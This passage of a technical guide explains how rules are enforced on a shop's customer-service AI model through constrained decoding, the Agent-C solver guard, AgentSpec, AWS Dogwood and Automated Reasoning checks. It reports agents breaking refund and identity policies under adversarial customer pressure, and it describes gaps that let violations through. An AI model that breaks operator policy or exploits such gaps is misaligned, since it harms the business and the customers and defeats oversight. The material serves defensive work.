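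Blocking tokens can't enforce the promise rule, because the assistant can word the same offer in too many ways to list. Banning the word "exception" would also block "I can't make an exception", which the shop wants the assistant to tell the customer.

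## Rules about free text: Ctrl-G and sequential Monte Carlo

The wording rule requires every refund message to state the processing time, but the assistant may do so in any sentence. An automaton that detects the phrase "business days" needs three states: the phrase has not begun, the latest word is "business", and the phrase is complete. Until the automaton reaches the third state, the mask blocks only the token that ends the answer.

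Suppose the model writes a full message without the processing time and gives the end marker a probability of 0.98. The mask blocks the marker and scales up the probabilities of the other tokens, so the model might add another pleasantry. It can go on like this until it reaches the length limit, and the message will still break the rule. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, prevented this with a mask that also counts the tokens left. In their function-calling test, which had a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking met the constraint 95% to 99% of the time and the counting mask always did. The counting mask slowed generation by 10%, compared with 8% for the ordinary mask.

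But a counting mask may leave the text unconstrained until the last moment and then force the phrase in. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. When they required a sentence to end with "in the park", an output from Guidance's engine finished "an heavily secured.in the park". Their own system, Ctrl-G, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

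If a fixed sentence is good enough, the shop's software can add it after the model has finished. The methods below are for cases where the required content has to fit into the rest of the message.

### How Ctrl-G looks ahead

As with openings A and B, an exact correction would require summing over every possible continuation. Ctrl-G instead uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, to estimate the chance of a compliant ending. This model is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves to a new state and emits a token. Both choices depend only on the current state, which makes the sum manageable.

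Ctrl-G works in four steps:

1. Sample text from the language model and train the hidden Markov model to imitate it. Zhang and colleagues used 5 million samples from TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Their hidden Markov model had 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters.
2. Write the rule as an automaton.
3. Work backwards from the end of the text. Let R_k(z, s) be the chance of a compliant ending with k tokens left, when the hidden state is z and the automaton is in state s. With no tokens left, R_0(z, s) is 1 if the text may end in s and 0 otherwise. For longer continuations,

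   R_k(z, s) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) Σ_x P(x | z′) R_{k−1}(z′, s′)

   where s′ is the automaton's state after reading token x.
4. While the language model writes, use this table to compute h(x), the estimated chance of a compliant ending if the next token is x. Then choose the token with probability

   q(x) = p(x) h(x) / Σ_y p(y) h(y)

Here p(x) is the language model's probability. Suppose the assistant has written "Your refund is on its way", and the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.7 and "and" 0.3. If h is 0.1 for the full stop and 0.4 for "and", the products are 0.07 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum raises the probability of "and" to 0.63, and the sentence can continue naturally with "and should arrive within five to seven business days". A mask would have left the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3.

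The rule is guaranteed because h is zero for any token that makes compliance impossible, which gives that token a probability of zero. An inaccurate hidden Markov model therefore makes the text clumsier but doesn't break the rule. The guarantee covers only what the automaton tests, so "It usually takes five to seven business days, but yours will arrive tomorrow" would pass because it contains the required phrase.

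### Results in 2024 and what followed

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on 800 story passages. The model had to continue a passage or fill a gap in it, and most tasks also required it to include up to three given phrases, keep to a word count, or both. Ctrl-G met these constraints every time. GPT-4, which received them in its prompt, met them in 57% of the continuations and 36% of the insertions. Human raters preferred GPT-4's continuations (4.40 to 4.08 on a five-point scale) but Ctrl-G's insertions (3.67 to 3.44). Both systems wrote 128 versions of each passage and submitted the most likely one, which would be expensive in a customer chat.

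GPT-4's performance is now a poor indication of how well prompting works. In an October 2026 test, the much newer GPT-5.4 included a required grammatical construction in about 95% of its replies with prompting alone.

An operator has to train the hidden Markov model once for each language model, but can then change the rules without retraining. Dang and colleagues needed about two hours on one graphics processor to generate the samples and up to three more to train the hidden Markov model. The time per token depends on the rule, because it grows in proportion to the size of the automaton.

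The hidden Markov model's short memory is also its main weakness. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave such a model the text "they fired the coach after just one", then replaced "coach" with "employee". Its predictions for the next word hardly changed, although "season" is much more likely after "coach". In a customer chat, such a model would make little use of what the customer had asked. The researchers therefore set its hidden state from the language model's internal representation of the text. Their version still included every required keyword and scored better on text quality. In a separate test, it slowed generation by 14%.

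*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) connects Ctrl-G to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, but uses Ctrl-G to steer a model's reasoning during training rather than to enforce rules in finished products.

### Many drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo estimates the chance of compliance by writing many drafts in parallel, so it doesn't need a second model of the language. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, built a fuller version that repeats three steps:

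1. Extend each draft by one token, using a mask if the rule allows one.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by Z, the share of probability the mask left at that step, and by the change in the score from any further checks.
3. Resample. The software draws a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so promising drafts get copied and poor ones disappear. In practice it does this only when a few drafts hold most of the weight.

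Each draft's weight is the product of the values of Z that masking divided by, so weighting the drafts cancels the distortion. In the example with openings A and B, 90 of 100 drafts begin with A and 10 with B. Suppose the values of Z multiply to 0.01 for every A draft and 1 for every B draft. The A drafts then have a total weight of 0.9 and the B drafts 10, so A's share falls from 90% to 0.9 / 10.9, or about 8%, which is correct.

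The correction becomes exact only as the number of drafts grows. With ten drafts, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none begins with B, and resampling cannot add an opening that no draft has.

The second step can also use checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. Loula and colleagues ran unfinished Python programs on test cases and checked whether the columns in a database query belonged to the right tables. With ten drafts, accuracy rose from 21% to 41% on the Python task, where they used no grammar. On the database queries, it was 53% for the model alone, 56% with a mask and 62% with the full method. Overall, the extra checks contributed more to these gains than correcting the distortion, which helped only modestly. The checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but at that rate they would add three seconds to a 100-token message. A shop could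 reduce this delay by checking only at the end of each sentence, much as Loula and colleagues checked Python at the end of each statement.

### Checking only a few tokens

Some rules exist only as a program that accepts or rejects a piece of text. Building a mask for such a rule requires running the program on every token in the vocabulary at every step. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this by drawing a token first and checking it afterwards. If the program rejects the token, the software draws again from the remaining tokens. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under a full mask, and the software usually checks only two or three candidates.

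Without a full mask, the software doesn't know Z, which it needs for the weights. It therefore continues drawing until it finds a second acceptable token, and then estimates

Ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number it rejected in both rounds. Take the choice between "credit" at 0.7 and the forbidden "PayPal" at 0.3, where Z is 0.7. There are three possible outcomes:

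| What the software draws | Probability | Estimate of Z |
|---|---|---|
| "credit", then "credit" | 0.49 | 1 |
| "credit", then "PayPal", then "credit" | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| "PayPal", then "credit", then "credit" | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The probability-weighted average of the estimates is exactly 0.7, although no single estimate equals 0.7. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimates are always correct on average, which is all that sequential Monte Carlo requires of them.

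The table shows the method's results with Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks. The middle column gives results for a single draft with the constraint applied at each step, and the next column gives results for five weighted drafts.

| Task | Model alone | One constrained draft | Five weighted drafts | Seconds per answer, alone and with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53% | 57% | 61% | 0.8 and 5.3 |
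| JSON documents | 68% | 78% | 90% | 2.4 and 10.5 |
| Planning goals | 3% | 18% | 53% | 1.1 and 2.6 |
| Molecules (score from 0 to 1) | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Text patterns | 57% | 99% | 99% | 0.1 and 0.4 |

On the text patterns, a full mask took 6.9 seconds per answer, about 50 times as long as the single constrained draft, which took 0.13 seconds. The weighted drafts improved results on three of the tasks, but every answer took longer than with one constrained draft.

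The JSON result also shows that the method does not guarantee a valid answer. The checker could detect some violations only late in the document, and with five drafts about a tenth of the output was still wrong. A final check can stop a bad draft from reaching the customer, but if every draft fails, the shop needs a fallback, such as a fixed message.

### A close match to the wording rule

McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, got chatbots for English learners to use a particular construction in each reply, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". Like the processing time, the construction could appear anywhere in the reply.

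A plain mask gives little early warning here because Z stays close to 1 until the model tries to finish. McCurdy and colleagues wrote two short Python functions for each rule. The first runs at every step and gives credit to a draft that contains an easily detected clue, such as the word "enjoy". The second runs once on the finished reply and parses the sentence to check for the construction. A model with half a billion parameters succeeded 58% of the time with one draft and 98% with eight. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger.

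For the shop, the first function could check for "business days" or "immediately". The second could look up how the shop is paying the refund and check that the message gives the right time for that method. The second function is stricter than an automaton that accepts either phrase, and staff with little programming experience could still read it.

Having a model write such functions is quicker but less reliable. McCurdy and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write them for 29 constructions, then had to revise eight by hand. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 drafts included 87% of the required constructions when a reply had to contain one, and 68% when it had to contain six. GPT-5.4 also wrote functions for almost all of the 1,222 constructions in a teaching catalogue. Using these functions and 16 drafts, the Llama model scored 89% at the lowest proficiency level and 75% at the highest. GPT-5.4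 scored 95% and 96% at those levels when it was only asked to use the construction.

An operator with a strong model may therefore not need sequential Monte Carlo for a single wording rule. If the model states the processing time in 95% of its messages, the shop can check each finished message and regenerate any that omit it, which takes 1.05 drafts per message on average. Sequential Monte Carlo is more useful when the model rarely complies on its own, for example when a small model runs on a customer's device or when several demanding rules apply at once.

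### Trying the promise rule

An automaton can ban any list of phrases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a way to keep a model from using offensive language. For the promise rule, banning more phrases than the single word "exception" would block more offers but also more refusals.

A list of words cannot catch every unauthorised offer, because whether an offer is authorised can depend on the facts of the case. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, "You can still send it back" is correct on day 20 and an unauthorised exception on day 40.

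*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes lexical constraints, which a formal language can express, from semantic ones such as politeness. It handles semantic constraints with a verifier that returns a probability. The promise rule needs a verifier like this, trained on examples of forbidden offers and permitted replies.

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, combined a learned scorer with look-ahead like Ctrl-G's. To keep the calculation exact, they gave each token one weight between 0 and 1 and multiplied the weights to score the whole text. Training takes seconds, a few hundred examples can be enough, and generation takes about 10% longer. But the scorer is in effect a weighted word list. Since no weight exceeds 1, adding "not" to a sentence can never improve its score, so "I can not make an exception" scores no better than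 "I can make an exception". Weng and colleagues acknowledge that such attributes don't fully break down into separate tokens.

The method works much better for toxicity, where individual words are strong evidence. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used the same type of scorer with their improved look-ahead and reduced the average toxicity score of GPT-2's output from 0.254 to 0.015. The maximum score fell less, from 0.385 to 0.152, so the model still produced some toxic text.

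Sequential Monte Carlo can use a scorer that reads whole sentences, because it scores only a few drafts. Loula and colleagues list criticism from another language model as a possible signal, and *Sampling for Quality* (2026) builds reward scores into the distribution it samples from. A shop could have a second model estimate, after every sentence, whether each draft offers an exception. That model would also need the order date to judge whether "You can still send it back" offers one.

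Suppose 10 of 100 drafts contain a forbidden offer. The scorer flags eight of them and gives each a weight of 0.1, but it misses the other two and gives them the full weight of 1, like the 90 harmless drafts. Weighting then reduces the share of forbidden offers from 10% to 2.8 / 92.8, or about 3%. Rejecting the eight outright would reduce it only to 2 / 92, or about 2%, because the two missed drafts would remain. More drafts would not help either, since the sampler is as likely to copy a missed draft as a harmless one. The remaining breaches depend on the scorer's errors, just as they depend on the judge's errors when a model judge reads the whole conversation afterwards.

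### Access to the model

Ctrl-G and sequential Monte Carlo need the probabilities of the possible next tokens at every step and control over which one the model uses. Sequential Monte Carlo also has to copy and drop unfinished drafts, so an operator using it can't show customers the text as the model writes it.

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has this access, and the researchers' code for both methods is public. A commercial service would have to build the methods into its own software or give customers the same control. Dang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, to their knowledge, Outlines, XGrammar and the OpenAI API only mask one step at a time. Operators that use such a service can still request several complete answers, check each one and send one that passes, but this wastes more text because the software can't abandon a bad draft early. In three of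 the four tasks that Loula and colleagues tested, resampling during generation did at least as well as weighting finished drafts, with a tenth as many drafts.

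## Checking the order of actions while a tool call is written: Agent-C

A fixed grammar can't enforce the shop's rule that the identity check must come before opening an order, because the call that opens an order has the same text whether or not the check has happened. Software that enforces the rule has to record the assistant's earlier actions and check each new call against them.

Agent-C checks the order of actions during generation. Adharsh Kamath and colleagues at the University of Illinois presented it in December 2025 in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. The operator writes the rules in a small formal language. When the model finishes a tool call, Agent-C checks it against the rules and the history using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. If the call fails the check, the software erases it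 and the model writes another.

### The rule language

Agent-C has five basic forms of rule, which operators can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(A, c, B, d) | If a call to tool A meets condition c, an earlier call to tool B must have met condition d |
| After(A, c, B, d) | If a call to A meets c, a later call to B must meet d |
| Seq(A, c, B, d) | The run must contain a call to A that meets c and, later, a call to B that meets d |
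| Forall(A, c) | Every call to A must meet c |
| Exists(A, c) | At least one call to A must meet c |

Before requires nothing unless the assistant calls A, whereas Seq requires both calls in every run. With simplified tool names, the order rule looks like this:

```
Before(
  open_order(order = o), True,
  f: find_customer(email = .*),
  output(f) != "not found" && state(owner(o)) == output(f)
)
```

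The first line names the call the rule restricts, and `o` stands for any order number. `True` means the rule applies to every such call. The next line names the call that must come first. The pattern `.*` matches any email address, and the label `f` lets the rule refer to that call's result.

The last line requires both that the lookup found a customer and that this customer owns the order. `output(f)` is the customer ID that the lookup returned. `state(owner(o))` comes from the company's records, which Agent-C reads through a small function that the tool's developer supplies. Without the ownership condition, customers could identify themselves correctly and then ask about a stranger's order.

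This version accepts only an email address. The *τ-bench* policy also accepts a name and zip code, so the full rule needs a second Before for that lookup, joined to the first by "or". Without it, the rule would block calls that the policy allows.

A refund also requires an identified customer, so the record rule can use the same form:

```
Before(
  refund(order = o, method = m), True,
  f: find_customer(email = .*),
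  state(owner(o)) == output(f) &&
  (state(same_method(o, m)) == true || contains(m, "gift_card"))
)
```

Here `same_method` looks up how the customer paid for the order and compares that with `m`. The two bars mean "or", so the refund also passes if the payment method's ID contains "gift_card".

The shop could express its number rule by replacing `True` with a real condition:

```
Before(
  refund(order = o, amount = a), a > 200,
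  g: ask_manager(order = p, amount = b),
  p == o && b == a && output(g) == "approved"
)
```

A refund of $150 doesn't meet the condition `a > 200`, so it needs no approval.

### What the solver tests

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is". If t and s are positions in the history, the order rule becomes:

Every call that opens an order comes after a call that looked up and found the customer who owns that order.

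Each entry in the history records the tool, its arguments, the relevant company records just before the call, and the tool's output. The solver takes the rules, the history and the proposed call, and checks whether the run could still satisfy every rule after that call. If the assistant's first action is to open an order, the call fails because no later action can add the identity check that should have come first.

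Rules that require a follow-up action give weaker protection. Suppose the shop required a stock update after every refund. The solver would allow the refund because the update could still follow. When the model writes ordinary text instead of another call, Agent-C adds an end marker to the history and runs the solver again. If the update is missing, the run ends in an error, but the customer has already received the money.

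*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later solver-based monitor, shares this limit. It blocks a call when a required earlier step is missing, but it has to wait until the run ends to check whether a required later step was taken.

### Writing, testing and erasing a call

With an open-weight model, Agent-C takes these steps:

1. The model writes the name of a tool, and a grammar keeps the call in the right format.
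2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, the software erases it and the model tries again.
3. When the call is complete, the software looks up the company records that the rules mention.
4. It adds the call and those records to the history provisionally, and the solver tests the result.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs and the software records its output.
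6. If the call fails, the software erases all of it, including the tool's name, and the model starts again.
7. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C calls a harmless tool named `emit_error`. This changes nothing in the company's systems, but it adds a message with the possible reasons to the prompt for the model's next step.

The solver runs only at step 4, so Agent-C tests complete calls even though it works during generation. A grammar that listed the permitted payment methods would have stopped a wrong method as the model wrote it. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver confirms it. If the solver reaches its two-minute time limit without an answer, Agent-C rejects the call, which may block a valid call but doesn't let a rule violation through.

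The erasing comes from an earlier system, *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024), which addresses the problem that generation software normally only moves forward. IterGen records where each part of the grammar starts and ends in the text, so a program can go back by one argument or one sentence without working out how many tokens that is. It also keeps the model's stored calculations for the text that isn't erased, so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

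To discourage the model from writing the same thing again, IterGen multiplies a token's probability by

(1 − γ)^α

where α is the number of times the software has erased that token and γ is a small penalty. Suppose the model gives "open_order" a probability of 0.5 and "find_customer" 0.3, and γ is 0.2. After one erasure, the figure for "open_order" falls to 0.4, then to 0.32 and then to 0.256, which is below 0.3. The penalty matters because Kamath and colleagues ran their open models at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Without a penalty, the model would write the same forbidden call every time.

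### Why closed models can only be asked again

Commercial providers don't reveal the probability of every possible next token, so with models such as Claude or GPT-5, Agent-C can't apply its grammar or erase part of a call. Instead, it waits for the complete answer, extracts the tool call and checks it with the solver. If the call fails, Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. The tool still runs only if the call passes, so the guarantee is the same.

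Kamath and colleagues compared both versions on the open model Qwen3-8B. Neither broke a formal rule. The version that erased calls completed 42% of retail tasks and 39% of airline tasks, while the version that asked again completed 37% of each. On airline tasks, asking again used 68% more input tokens per step and discarded about 498 output tokens per step, compared with 23 for erasing.

Erasing therefore reduces the compute Agent-C needs and makes it somewhat more useful, but the guarantee comes from the test before the tool runs. An operator could get the same guarantee by using the solver only for that test, without changing how the model generates text.

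### The customer who wanted PayPal

Mia Garcia, the customer who tried to get Sonnet 4.5 to refund a credit card purchase to PayPal, is one of the simulated customers in these tests. She wants to return everything in her order. Her instructions are that, if the agent cites the policy, she should call that unacceptable, threaten to complain and refuse a transfer to a human.

Agent-C looks up the order and finds that PayPal was not the original payment method. The PayPal account's ID doesn't contain "gift_card" either. Both alternatives in the record rule are false, and no later action can change that, so the solver rejects the refund. In the test, the agent refused to send the money to PayPal and passed the case to a human.

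Garcia's threats can influence what the model writes but not the solver, which receives only calls, outputs and records. The transfer may not have followed the written policy, which reserves transfers for requests the agent can't handle. The agent could have offered a refund to Garcia's credit card instead.

### Results on *τ-bench*

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 199 tasks, of which 115 were retail and 50 were airline tasks from *τ-bench*, and 34 were adversarial tasks they wrote themselves, like Garcia's. With Agent-C, the share of runs that followed the formal rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Three open Qwen3 models averaged 38% without a guard, 74% with DynaGuard (a second language model that judges each call), 82% with AgentSpec (a rule system), and 100% with Agent-C.

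Unguarded agents score lower on the adversarial tasks. In the 17 adversarial retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule 13 times and completed the harmful action five times. The table covers only the ordinary tasks. "Success" means the agent completed the task and followed the formal rules.

| Model and guard | Retail: followed rules | Retail: success | Airline: followed rules | Airline: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
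| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5 alone | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |

For the two kinds of task together, success rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, according to the abstract of the conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. (The abstract of the December 2025 version gives higher figures, which don't match its own results.)

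A guard that rejects calls can raise the success rate because a rejection may prompt the model to complete the step it skipped. In one retail task, Qwen3-8B tried to open a customer's order before looking up the customer. After Agent-C rejected the call, the model looked the customer up by name and zip code and then completed the kettle exchange. Without the guard, the exchange would have counted as a failure even if the customer had received the right kettle.

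On the airline tasks, Sonnet 4.5 had broken a rule in 30% of its runs, but removing all the breaches raised its success rate by only 1.5 percentage points. After a wrong action was blocked, the agent often still failed to take the right one. The known faults in the original airline tasks may also have limited the scores.

### AgentSpec as the baseline

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses simpler rules. Each rule has a trigger event, a condition to check, and an enforcement step to take if the condition holds. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement step is to ask the user. Other rules can stop the agent, run a fixed action instead, or have the model reconsider.

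AgentSpec worked well in its developers' own tests. In one, a household robot agent stopped carrying out hazardous instructions altogether, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. But in the comparison with Agent-C, AgentSpec failed to enforce restrictions on cancelling flights. It also let an agent try to open someone else's order, because it checked that the customer was identified but not that she owned the order.

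Kamath and colleagues attribute such failures to AgentSpec's inability to express conditions on company records. This may be too harsh, because AgentSpec's checks can be ordinary Python functions, and a developer could presumably write one that queries the order database. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules for the comparison, so the 82% depends partly on how well they translated the policy.

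### Time

Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec, 494 with DynaGuard and 333 without a guard. Agent-C added 44% to the unguarded time. The increase was larger for smaller models. Qwen3-8B took 331 seconds per retail task with Agent-C and 149 without it. Some of the extra time probably went into identity checks and other steps that the unguarded agent had skipped.

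### Rules written by a model

Few operators employ anyone who can write formal logic. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, the list of tools and one example rule, and had it write the other rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B scored 100% for following the rules and 42% for task success on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules.

In the published example, both the handwritten rule and Sonnet's rule for opening a customer's profile require an earlier identity lookup. Sonnet's rule, as printed, omits the handwritten rule's requirement that the profile belong to the customer found by the lookup, so an agent could identify Alice and then open Bob's profile. Kamath and colleagues describe both rules as correct. They tested Sonnet's rules only on ordinary tasks, where customers seldom ask for someone else's data, so the test was unlikely to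 reveal this omission.

Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of model-written rules more directly by having OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the household robot and testing them on hazardous instructions that o1 had not seen. Of the actions the rules flagged, 95.6% were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Such rules rarely block anything harmless, so an operator might not notice how many hazards they miss.

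### Order rules in a commercial product

Operators can already buy a service that enforces rules about the order of actions without using a solver. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language for writing policies that check each tool call against earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the manual for the service that runs Dogwood, gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the past hour. The shop could require an identity lookup in the same way. Dogwood's rules apply at the gateway between the model and the tools, so they work equally well with open and closed models.

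The service checks at most the past 24 hours, so a manager's approval on Friday no longer counts on Monday. It also keeps a separate history for each session. This works well for the order rule, because a customer who opens a new chat has to identify themselves again. But it weakens a limit on total refunds, because the total restarts at zero in each new chat.

A Dogwood rule can also easily be wrong while looking right. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example with simultaneous requests, the problem that MasuGate addresses. It compares two versions of a $5,000 cap that differ by a single word. The version that adds up completed transfers allows three simultaneous transfers of $2,000, while the version that adds up requests blocks the third.

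### What the 100% covers

Kamath and colleagues proved that Agent-C never issues a call that breaks the formal rules, provided the earlier history complied with them. They then measured conformance by analysing the recorded calls. Given the proof, any score below 100% would have pointed to a bug in the software or the measurement. The score doesn't show whether the formal rules match the company's policy.

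The policy permits refunds to an existing gift card, but the formal condition only requires the ID to contain "gift_card", so an invented gift card ID would pass. This does no harm in *τ-bench*, because the refund tool rejects payment methods that aren't in the customer's profile. If a shop's refund tool lacked that check, Agent-C would allow refunds to invented cards.

Agent-C also can't verify that a customer has consented to a change. The retail policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change to an order, but Agent-C can't read the conversation. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the model calls to record that the customer has agreed. The solver can check only that the model made this call. The identity check is stronger because it uses evidence from the company's customer database.

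Testing against independent labels shows more realistically how well formal rules represent a policy. The *VIGIL* monitor compiles written requirements into conditions for a solver. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. An operator that measures its agent with the same formal rules it enforces would not see such missed violations and false alarms. *AgentLTL* (2026), for example, uses one rule language both to score finished runs and to block calls before they run, so a mistranslated rule will let the same bad call through both checks.

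Agent-C also allows any call that no rule forbids. About half the breaches that Quan and colleagues found with DeepSeek involved rules nobody had written down, so a solver would have had no rule to check those calls against. Dogwood instead denies every call that no rule permits. *Sapien* (2026) goes further by having the operator describe the permitted sequences of calls, and any call outside them fails. This protects better against forgotten rules but blocks legitimate sequences that nobody anticipated.

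Agent-C checks only tool calls. In the five-rule shop, it can enforce the number, order and record rules, provided the translations and records are correct. It can't enforce the wording and promise rules, because they concern what the assistant tells the customer. The shop could move its refund notice into a tool that inserts the processing time, and use a Before rule to require a completed refund first. But the model would still write its other messages without these checks.

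## Checking a drafted answer with a logic solver: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks use the same kind of solver as Agent-C, but apply it to the assistant's message to the customer, which Agent-C's solver never checks. Language models translate the operator's policy into logic once, in advance. They then translate each drafted answer into logic, and the solver checks it against the translated policy. AWS advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the operator's rules.

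### From a policy document to rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how the service works. The operator uploads a policy document, and the software splits it into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements it can express in logic and writes variables and rules for them. The software then merges the passages and combines variables that seem to mean the same thing.

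Suppose the shop's document reads "The assistant may refund up to $200. Larger refunds need a manager's approval." The model might write three variables:

| Variable | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| refundAmount | Number | Dollars the customer would get back |
| managerApproved | True or false | Whether a manager has approved this refund |
| refundAllowed | True or false | Whether the customer can have this refund |

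It would also write two rules. In the notation AWS uses, the operator comes first, so `(=> x y)` means "if x, then y":

```
(=> (or (<= refundAmount 200) managerApproved) refundAllowed)
(=> (and (> refundAmount 200) (not managerApproved)) (not refundAllowed))
```

The descriptions matter as much as the rules, because the models later use them to match a user's words to variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a variable for months of service. If its description doesn't include an instruction to convert years into months, the models may not produce a usable translation when an employee writes "2 years".

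Staff who can't read logic can still correct the result. The service shows each rule in plain English, built from templates so that no model can introduce a mistake. It also generates scenarios that the rules permit and asks staff whether they could really happen. If the model had written 2,000 instead of 200, a scenario might show a $1,500 refund allowed without approval, and anyone at the shop would spot the problem.

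AWS has automated more of this work since the launch. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a feature that generates test questions and answers from the policy document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a process that revises the policy until it passes the operator's tests. This saves effort, but the revised policy can still be wrong about cases the tests don't cover.

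Some corrections need a person with authority over the policy. When An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy, they found that a clause about departures delayed by at least five hours didn't make clear whether a passenger who still took the flight could claim. Only the airline can decide what it meant, so a model can't resolve the ambiguity.

The translation also contained a contradiction. Early in the document, the policy denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The model turned both passages into absolute rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The shop would create the same kind of contradiction if it added a rule against PayPal refunds, since the first rule above already allows every refund of up to $200. To avoid this, it would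 have to add the payment method to that rule's conditions.

Correcting the Ryanair policy took several hours of human work. A much longer, 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, and few companies would be willing to review them one by one.

### One draft about the refund cap

A customer writes, "My $250 lamp arrived broken. Can I have my money back?" The assistant drafts the answer "Yes, you can have the full $250 back." The models translate the exchange into a premise P, which covers the facts it takes as given, and a claim C:

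```
P: (= refundAmount 250)
C: refundAllowed
```

The solver first looks for a case in which the policy's rules and the premises hold but the claim is false. It finds one with managerApproved set to false, so the claim doesn't follow from the policy. It then looks for a case in which the rules, the premises and the claim all hold. It finds one with managerApproved set to true, so the claim doesn't contradict the policy either. The service labels the claim "satisfiable" and returns both cases.

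The two cases differ in whether a manager has approved the refund, which is exactly what the draft left out. The shop's software can send the draft and both cases back to the assistant and ask for a new version. The assistant writes, "You can have the full $250 back once a manager approves it." The new translation is:

```
P: (and (= refundAmount 250) managerApproved)
C: refundAllowed
```

The solver now finds no case in which M and P hold and C is false, because the first rule excludes it. The answer is valid, and the shop can send it.

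If the first draft had added "and you don't need a manager for that", P would have included `(not managerApproved)` and the finding would have been "invalid". An operator that blocks only invalid answers would stop this version but send the original draft, which promises $250 without any condition. For a satisfiable answer, AWS suggests rewriting it, asking the customer for the missing fact, or sending it with a caveat, and a shop should choose rewriting when the answer promises money.

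The solver is most useful when conditions interact. An and colleagues invented a park with a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and prepaid credits that cost less than their face value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. The obvious calculation gives $35.75, and both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged the answer correct. But buying $15 of credits for $9 brings the total down to about $35.34, even though using credits reduces the discount. The solver found that case. (Both models are old by now, and newer ones may well find it too.)

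### Seven findings

| Finding | When the service reports it | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P imply C | "You can have $150 back." |
| Invalid | M and P imply that C is false | "You can have $250 back without a manager's approval." |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither | "You can have $250 back." |
| Impossible | M contradicts P | A $150 PayPal refund, under the contradictory rules above |
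| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "Your $250 order qualifies for a refund." |
| Too complex | The text or its logic is too long | A message with dozens of linked claims |
| No translations | No variable fits the text | "The lamp also comes in green." |

The service checks for impossible premises before it checks whether claims are valid. Contradictory premises logically imply everything, so if it checked validity first, an answer based on them would count as proved. When an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst result for any single claim.

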